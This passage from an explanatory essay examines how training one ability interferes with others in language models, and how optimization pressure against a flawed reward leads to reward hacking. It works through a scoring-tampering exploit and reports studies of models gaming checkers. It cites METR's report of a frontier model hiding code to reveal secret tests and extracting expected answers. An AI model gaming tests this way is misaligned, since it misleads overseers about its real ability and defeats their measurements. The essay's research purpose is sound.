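Where the changes fall matters more for interference. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that began from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. So training on two domains can change the same weights while leaving others unchanged. This overlap does not show whether the weights change in the same direction. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that, unlike models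 fine-tuned on examples, models trained by reinforcement learning do not settle on shared directions of change, which could make them harder to merge.

### Why developers train domains separately

Several developers now train a separate specialist for each domain and then combine the specialists into one model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter model, gives interference as a reason. It describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse.

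Xiaomi's developers used reinforcement learning to train specialists in areas such as coding, search, mathematics and safety. They then combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and the specialist for that domain, called the teacher, grades every token by

log(probability the teacher gives the token / probability the student gives it)

The grade is positive where the teacher would have been more likely to write that token. The limit of one bit per attempt does not apply here because every token is graded.

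The report gives no figures for the see-saw itself, such as how much writing ability the mathematics specialist lost. It does compare the student with the best available teacher on 12 tests, including these:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
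| Research on the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Difficult requests (Arena-Hard) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student beat the best teacher on eight of the 12 tests. It fell below its own earlier score on only two, by 0.6 points on a science test and 3.9 on creative writing. Creative writing is probably the hardest of these abilities to measure, so its decline fits the pattern of the teacher's neglected discussions. But this is a single score, and the report does not explain the decline.

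The same report contains evidence of the opposite effect. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved the model's performance in mathematics, general reasoning and other tool use. Xiaomi's developers attribute their base model's weaker factual recall to its limited number of parameters, but they don't make that claim about the see-saw. On a test of factual recall, the base model scored 20.6, against 35.3 for Kimi-K2, which has over a trillion parameters.

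In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) also separated domains, but mainly for convenience, training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on one domain after another. A simple rule can check an answer in mathematics, but checking a program means running it, which takes orders of magnitude longer. By training on mathematics alone, developers can update the model without waiting for programs to run. Training on one domain at a time also lets them choose settings to suit each.

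Wang and colleagues found that later stages rarely lowered scores from earlier ones. In their earlier work, training on mathematics improved programming, and subsequent training on programming did not harm mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model finished above its starting point on every test for which they report a change, including gains of 0.7 points on general knowledge and 15.1 on one programming test. These overall gains could hide small losses between stages, but they make it unlikely that training on one domain caused large losses in another.

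Wang and colleagues also dispute the common assumption that small models lack room for both quick answers and long reasoning. Some developers had gone back to releasing a separate model for each, after models that did both proved worse at reasoning. Wang and colleagues closed that gap in a model with 8 billion parameters, without adding more. They gave it both kinds of answer to the same general prompts, used a tag in the prompt to show which kind to write, and divided each batch of human-preference training equally between the two.

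Developers commonly combine specialists into a single model, at very different model sizes. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve into a model with 250 billion parameters to avoid "trading one domain's peak for another's". *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) justifies the method for a model about a thousandth the size of Xiaomi's by arguing that joint training must reconcile "potentially competing updates". If a lack of parameters were the main reason for training specialists, the largest models should need them least.

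The popularity of specialists is weak evidence of interference, since separate training has the practical advantages that NVIDIA's developers describe. Specialists' poor performance outside their own domains is also weak evidence. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) found that each of its specialists in images and related tasks led in its own domain and trailed in the others. But several had trained only on their own domain after the base model, so they may have trailed because they lacked training in the other domains, not because they had lost ability in them.

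### A test with the model's size held fixed

A better test of the cause is to stop training from disturbing old abilities without adding parameters. In the two-parameter example, training on task 1 from (−0.5, −0.866) spoiled task 2. A change along (0.866, −0.5) is at right angles to task 2's input, so it doesn't change task 2's output. Such changes make up the null space of task 2. If training keeps only the part of each step that lies in this null space, the model ends at (1, −1.73), which solves both tasks.

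The one-parameter model has no such direction. Projection would remove every step, so the model would keep task 2 but never learn task 1. If a model does learn a new task under projection and keeps its old abilities, it had enough capacity for both.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning for safety by projecting each safety gradient into the null space of general tasks. The paper reports better safety than existing methods, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics, programming or following instructions. The method needed only 40% of a public safety dataset.

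*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses gradients instead. It takes a few hundred general examples, computes the gradient of the model's loss on each kind, and builds a set U of perpendicular directions that span these gradients. Each safety gradient g then becomes

g − U(Uᵀg)

Unlike PCGrad, this method removes the shared part of two gradients even when that part would have helped, so it keeps the reference abilities steady but loses any gains the tasks would have shared. The loss on ordinary text never quite reaches zero, so the reference examples keep producing a gradient that the method can use to protect those abilities.

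The paper tested two models of similar size. Training first used example answers and then pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model and test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusing harmful requests | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, broad knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
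| Qwen2.5-7B, altered wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, refusing harmful requests | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, broad knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, altered wording (AdvGLUE) | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |

Projection recovered 97% of Qwen's loss in instruction following, and the model refused slightly more harmful requests than under ordinary training. So a shortage of parameters cannot have caused that loss. For Llama, projection recovered 60% of the loss but somewhat reduced safety. However, Qwen's score for broad knowledge fell further with projection than without it.

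With projection, the direction of the change to the model's weights mattered as well as its size. Averaging the weights from before and after training is a direct way to make the change smaller, but the averaged Qwen model scored 73.4 on refusals and 60.4 on following instructions, worse on both than the projected model.

We would most expect small models to run out of capacity. On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning on safety examples cut the score for following instructions from 22.6 to 17.2. With projection, the score instead rose to 23.8 and refusals fell by only about a point, so even this model had spare capacity for safety training.

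Training fewer parameters did not give the same protection. In the paper, training Qwen through an adapter lowered its instruction-following score to 29.4, compared with 51.9 after ordinary training. The adapter may have left fewer ways to avoid the damage, or its settings may have been too aggressive.

Projection protects only what the reference examples cover, which is a problem for unmeasured abilities. In tests that trained Qwen only on pairs of answers, its score on a set of hard factual questions fell from 3.33% to 1.57%. Reference examples about helpfulness raised it only to 1.94%, while adding examples about truthfulness restored it to 3.35%. The directions also shift during training. When they were computed only once, at the start, the score was 1.50%, no better than with no projection. Recomputing them takes time, and in one comparison fine-tuning took almost three hours instead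 of less than two.

### Data, step size, style and the developer's attention

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* does not attribute all of the alignment tax to conflicting gradients, and other causes could make domains interfere even in a model with spare capacity. One is the data mix, since more attempts at programs leave fewer for essays. Another is step size. In Zhu and colleagues' learning-rate experiment, larger steps visibly changed many more weights under the same kind of reward.

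A third possible explanation is shared habits of style, which fits the small capacity estimates well. If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to write at greater length or check its work, it needs few bits, but the habit can spread to every answer. Thinking Machines Lab observed longer reasoning whether training changed a small adapter or the whole model. A habit that helps with a proof can spoil a short letter. More parameters would not prevent this, but a signal for when the habit applies might. Tags for quick and long answers seem to have had this effect in NVIDIA's model.

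The developer's attention is also limited. Xiaomi's developers built 120,000 coding tasks for their agents, with an automated system that prepares a working environment for each. For web pages, they wrote a checker that uses a video of the page running. For qualities such as helpfulness, they used a language model that grades answers against a written list of criteria. Someone had to design each of these, and could not spend the same time on another.

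This brings effort cost back, with the developer in the role of the teacher. Staff hours are costly, work on coding leaves less time for work on writing, and progress on coding shows more clearly on benchmarks. The positive C₁₂ is now part of the staff's cost of effort, so a larger model does not by itself reduce it. It is not known how much of the observed interference this causes, because technical reports don't list what developers could have built instead of what they did.

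Training separate specialists resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. This approach helps a neglected ability only if someone trains a specialist for it. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the best teacher for creative writing was the general model itself.

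## Stronger optimization and failures of the measure without scarce capacity

Rewarding one quality of a network's answers could make another worse even if the network had unlimited parameters and dimensions. We can check this by assuming that training can give any probability to any answer. The outcome then depends only on the starting model, the reward and the optimization pressure, so any damage to an unrewarded quality cannot come from scarce capacity.

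### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let π(x) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer x, r(x) the reward for that answer, and μ(x) its probability after training. Developers often choose μ to maximize

(average of r under μ) − (1/p) · KL(μ‖π)

KL(μ‖π) is the average under μ of log(μ(x)/π(x)), in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. The number p is the optimization pressure. Raising it makes the penalty lighter, so training moves the model further for the sake of reward. The solution is

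μ*(x) = π(x) · exp(p · r(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of π(x) · exp(p · r(x)) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take the logarithm of the formula and rearrange it to get r(x) = (1/p) · [log(μ*(x)/π(x)) + log Z]. Putting this into the objective turns it into

(1/p) · log Z − (1/p) · KL(μ‖μ*)

The first term does not depend on μ. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so μ* is the only optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof.

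Training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(p · reward) and rescales. If one answer earns 1 unit of reward more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 7 at p = 2 and 22,000 at p = 10. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a larger network can at most come closer to this optimum.

Now take a quality q that the reward ignores. As p rises, the probability of answer x changes at the rate μ*(x) · (r(x) − average reward). Multiplying by q(x) and adding up over all answers gives

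rate of change of the average of q = covariance of q and r under μ*

The quality improves without any reward of its own if answers with high rewards also tend to have more of it, and gets worse if they tend to have less. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also derives the total change, which is the covariance of q with exp(p · r) under the starting model, divided by Z.

### Passing tests with messier code

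Suppose a developer rewards a model with 1 when its program passes a set of tests and 0 when it fails. Users also want clean code, which the reward doesn't measure. Before training, 30% of the model's programs pass and are clean, 30% pass and are messy, 30% fail and are clean, and 10% fail and are messy. So 60% of all programs are clean, but only 50% of passing programs are clean. The covariance between passing and being clean is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.6, or −0.06.

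| Pressure p | Programs that pass | Programs that are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 55% |
| 2 | 92% | 52% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 50.1% |

The share of clean code falls towards 50% and no further. Once nearly every program passes, almost all programs earn the same reward, so the covariance is close to zero and more pressure changes almost nothing. If 10% of all programs had instead been clean and failing, and 30% messy and failing, the clean share would have started at 40% and risen towards 50%.

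The penalty on KL divergence plays the same role as the teacher's effort cost. Let C be the smallest KL divergence at which the model can reach a given share of passing programs and a given share of clean ones. Training raises the passing share until C₁ = p and leaves the clean share where C₂ = 0. These are the teacher's two conditions, with p in place of the piece rate. At the start of training, C₁₂ is 1.11 and C₂₂ is 4.44, so the clean share falls by a quarter of a point for each point the passing share gains. The penalty therefore makes the two tasks substitutes, even though nothing in the model is scarce.

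This cross term arises because the starting model's failing programs happen to be cleaner than its passing ones. That pattern is easy to change in this example. Moving entirely to passing programs takes 0.51 nats of KL divergence if half of them are clean, and 0.53 if the clean share stays at 60%. The code gets messier during training because nothing in the reward offsets the extra 0.02 nats. At p = 5, a bonus of 0.08 for clean code would keep the share at 60%, but the developer would need some way to score cleanliness.

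*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as a regime in which a rising proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. By that definition, the messier code is not necessarily overoptimization. If users care equally about passing and cleanliness, the sum of the two shares can serve as the true reward. That sum rises from 1.2 to 1.5, so users are better off overall despite losing some cleanliness.

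### A rare exploit

The model could also write a messy program that tampers with the scoring and earns a reward of 2 without solving the problem. If this program has a starting probability of one in a million, it is unlikely to appear in an ordinary test. But each unit of pressure multiplies its odds relative to an honest passing program by e, or about 2.7.

| Pressure p | Exploit's share, starting at one in a million | Clean code in that case | Exploit's share, starting at one in ten thousand |
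|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02% | 50.1% | 2.4% |
| 8.7 | 1% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 48% | 79% |
| 13.3 | 50% | 25% | 99% |
| 16 | 94% | 3% | 99.9% |

The clean share no longer stops at 50%. It stays close to that level for a long time and then collapses. The exploit takes half of all programs when its starting probability times e^p equals the 0.6 that honest passing programs started with, so

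p at one half = log(0.6 / starting probability)

The exploit's share of programs rises from 10% to 90% as p rises from 11.1 to 15.5. Because the threshold depends on a logarithm, an exploit that is a hundred times as likely at the start takes over at a pressure only 4.6 units lower. At a given pressure, though, the difference in share can be large, as the row for p = 10 shows.

This is overoptimization. If an exploiting program is worth nothing, the share of useful programs rises from 60% to more than 99% at p = 5, then falls to 50% at p = 13.3 and 6% at p = 16. The average reward rises from 0.6 to 1.94 over the same range, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

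A cap on the KL divergence itself would help in this example. At p = 10 the trained model is 0.8 nats from its starting point, and at p = 16 it is 12.7 nats away, so a limit of 1 nat would hold the exploit to about 5% of programs. The same limit would not contain an exploit with a very large reward. If an answer that the starting model gives one time in a million earned a reward of 1,000, producing it 1% of the time would add 10 to the average reward and require a divergence of only 0.08 nats.

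*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies the general version of this problem, in which errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly. A model can then earn a very high average reward while staying close to its starting point and being no more useful than before. The paper notes that training may not produce such a model, and that a bounded reward prevents this failure. A pass-or-fail test is bounded, which limits the reward for an exploit, but training can still favor the exploit.

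### Early experiments on size and pressure

The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Real networks approach it imperfectly, and developers usually can't observe the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the second difficulty by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. A reward model is a network that scores answers. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the gold one, optimized a language model against these imitations, and recorded the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

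d(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling

d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

α and β are fitted constants. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). Beyond the peak, more optimization lowers the gold score. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Under the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

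Random error in the reward cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra point from the reward model still goes with an average gain of half a point in the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

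The size of the model under training mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the imitation's score and the gold score was about the same. They tested only two sizes, and they warned that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

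Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents from scratch to control traffic, respond to an epidemic, give insulin and play a video game, using nine faulty rewards in all. Within each setting, they varied the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. Larger agents tended to earn more of the faulty reward, but in five of the nine cases the true reward fell, suddenly in four of them.

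In one traffic simulation, the true aim was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from a side road onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car before it merged. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway and no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car never finished its journey. The extra capacity caused the damage by letting the agent find or carry out a strategy that the smaller networks did not use.

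Pan and colleagues also varied training length and the precision of agents' actions separately from model size. In the video game, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true one. In a traffic task, agents of a fixed size that could control their acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In most cases, the two rewards were still positively correlated in the trained agent's behavior. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric reason why a good correlation early in training offers little assurance that the true reward will keep rising. It treats the possible policies as a solid with flat faces. Moving towards more proxy reward can raise the true reward until the path meets a face. The path must then turn along that face, which may lower the true reward.

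Large models appeared to do better in a third experiment. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Under the same penalties, the smallest model moved further from its starting point and overoptimized almost at once, while the largest was less prone to overoptimization.

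Summary length also explained more of the learned preferences of smaller models than of larger ones. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features such as length. Here, scarce capacity leads the small model to mislearn the goal, which differs from crowding out, where a model loses an old ability for lack of room.

These results are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues. In direct training, the same network learns what people prefer and how to write, so a larger network also improves the measure. Gao and colleagues used a separate network for each task, varied their sizes independently, and found that most of the benefit came from a larger reward model, the network that learns what people prefer.

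### Newer experiments with language models

The most useful recent experiments keep the measure fixed and vary the size of the model trained on it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini set the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria, and three stronger models then checked the same answers. For criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit, Mahmoud and colleagues counted how often all three stronger models rejected that credit.

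For models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate of false credit began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, with no visible difference between sizes. This is possibly because the errors were easy to trigger. A lenient checker might accept half of a two-part requirement, or a mention of the right topic in place of the right claim. A small model triggers such errors as readily as a large one, whereas stopping a car on a side road required a larger network.

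Improving the checker made much more difference than changing the model size. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker for the 7-billion-parameter model, false credit in medicine stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise. Judges who did not use the criteria still preferred the model as it was before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, a distortion similar to the one in the teacher's school.

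Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that the effect of the writing model's size can depend on the judge. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, with a 4-billion-parameter model judging pairs of stories and a separate 32-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger writers did better throughout the range. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the two smallest writers reached their best gold rating near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter writer near step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter writer near step 130.

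The largest writer also had the highest peak, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would still prefer it. Its early decline fits the idea that larger models find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues point out that the results don't establish this mechanism. Stronger pressure also wasn't always harmful. When they reduced the KL penalty fiftyfold for a writer trained on verdicts alone, its best gold rating rose.

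Those ratings did not reflect a loss of variety. At its best checkpoint, the 4-billion-parameter writer trained on a verdict-only judge of the same size began 94% of its stories with the same line. The gold standard judged stories in pairs, so it could not penalize this repetition. A developer has to compare many outputs to notice a loss of variety, and a reward that scores each answer or pair separately will usually miss it.

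### Finding an exploit in the first place

The exploit formula assumes that training can raise the probability of any answer, however rare, but reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model tries. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with loopholes in the scoring. The runs produced more than 19.3 million attempts, or about 59,000 each. In a run of that length, an exploit with a probability of one in a million per attempt has about a 6% chance of appearing at least once, while one with a probability of one in ten thousand would almost certainly appear.

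An exploit's starting probability therefore matters more in practice than its logarithm in the formula suggests, because it determines both whether training ever begins to reward the exploit and how much pressure the exploit needs to take over.

Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploit a loophole. A higher rate of hacking before training did not always mean an earlier onset. Among runs that started from the same model, onset also varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each problem. It came earlier when there were more attempts per problem and when easy problems came first. Onset also varied by chance between runs with identical settings.

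They then built a simulator of how hacking spreads and fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model. It predicted the larger model's median onset of hacking under new settings with an average error of 11.3%. The simulator took each model's initial behavior as input, and apart from that difference, hacking seems to have spread similarly in the two sizes. This comparison, too, covers only two fairly small models.

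Making an exploit harder to find reduces its use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a word puzzle in a computer's files at six levels of difficulty, from an obvious location to an encrypted file deep among many folders. On average, the five models tested used the solution less often at each harder level. Two of them always cheated when the file was in plain view and never did at any harder level. A more skilled model could presumably search further, which would raise the exploit's starting probability.

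Greater skill can also make exploits less common, because a better programmer has more honest solutions for training to reinforce. Suppose an exploit earns exactly the same reward as an honest pass, so optimization pressure raises the probability of both by the same factor. If a model initially passes honestly 60% of the time and exploits one time in ten thousand, the exploit never exceeds 0.02% of its programs. On a harder problem, where the model initially passes honestly only one time in a million but still exploits one time in ten thousand, the exploit ends up as 99% of its programs.

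This may explain a pattern in *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on large programming projects. Models with better general knowledge had a smaller gap on its measure of reward hacking, but the gap widened as tasks got longer. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. The models differed in training as well as size, so the result is only indirect evidence about scale.

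### Cheating by a frontier model

In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

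The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Its estimate for this model was about 11 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as reliable.

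Frontier models still exploit tests, so scale has not removed the problem. But the evaluation does not isolate the effect of size, and a smaller model trained in the same way might have cheated more or less often. The models METR compared differ in training methods, data and the amount of reinforcement learning, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect the rate of cheating.

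A larger reward model does not reliably fix the measure either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scorer. The largest did worse than some models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on most kinds of exploit. Gao and colleagues found a steady benefit from size, but their reward models shared a design and training data. The models in *HARVE* came from different developers.

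### Size and pressure together

A larger model can have less interference between tasks and still be more vulnerable to a faulty measure. Extra width shrinks the packing residual, so rewarding one ability disturbs unrelated ones less. The added size can also give the model skills, such as finding mistakes in a scoring program, that make a difficult exploit more likely to appear during training.

Suppose that interference costs a small model 5 points of clean code and a large model 1 point, and that the tampering exploit starts at one in a million for the small model and one in ten thousand for the large one. Subtracting the cost of interference from the earlier shares gives these results:

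| | Weak pressure (p = 2) | Strong pressure (p = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 47% clean; interference adds noticeably to the loss | 43% clean; the exploit makes up 3.5% of programs |
| Large model | 51% clean; little interference | 10% clean; the exploit makes up 79% of programs |

In this invented example, the larger model writes cleaner code than the smaller one below about p = 6.3 and messier code above it. A developer who compared the two models after light training would choose the wrong one for heavy training. Whether the larger model loses its advantage as pressure rises depends on the assumptions. If both models could find the exploit equally easily, the larger one would have slightly cleaner code at every pressure. If the larger model also solved more problems honestly, its advantage might grow.

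The table can be too optimistic about small models under strong optimization pressure. Rafailov and colleagues' smallest model overoptimized quickly, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could exploit the loopholes that Deng and colleagues studied. Simple exploits need little skill, so the low share in the table applies only to exploits that a small model rarely finds by chance.

The most worrying examples come from large models under strong optimization pressure, but there are few controlled comparisons of such models. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment reaches 32 billion parameters and finds no effect of size, while METR's evidence comes from a frontier model with no smaller counterpart. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical argument about agents that maximize a fixed reward based on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions,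 a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. Random behavior is safe, and limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount gives a valuable result.

Their agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest reward, which real training does not guarantee. The argument supports the change from safe to dangerous in the table's bottom row as pressure rises, but it doesn't show how large a model or how much training this would take. The harm comes from what the reward leaves out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of scarce resources in the world.

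The weak-pressure column has the least direct evidence. Researchers studying reward hacking usually train a model until the measure fails, and they seldom track an ability unrelated to the exploit. The joint-training experiments in which interference shrank with model size did not involve a faulty reward. In a survey of earlier work, Canale lists findings that reward hacking gets worse with scale, gets better, or stays roughly the same, and notes that most such comparisons cover only two to five model sizes.

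Rafailov and colleagues came close to filling in the whole table by combining three model sizes with seven penalty strengths. But changing the model size also changed the measure. A cleaner test would use one fixed reward, train several sizes of the same model at several optimization pressures, and separately record two qualities that are not rewarded. The first would be one that the exploit damages directly, such as honest solutions to the problems. The second would be an unrelated ability, such as translation, which should get worse only through interference.
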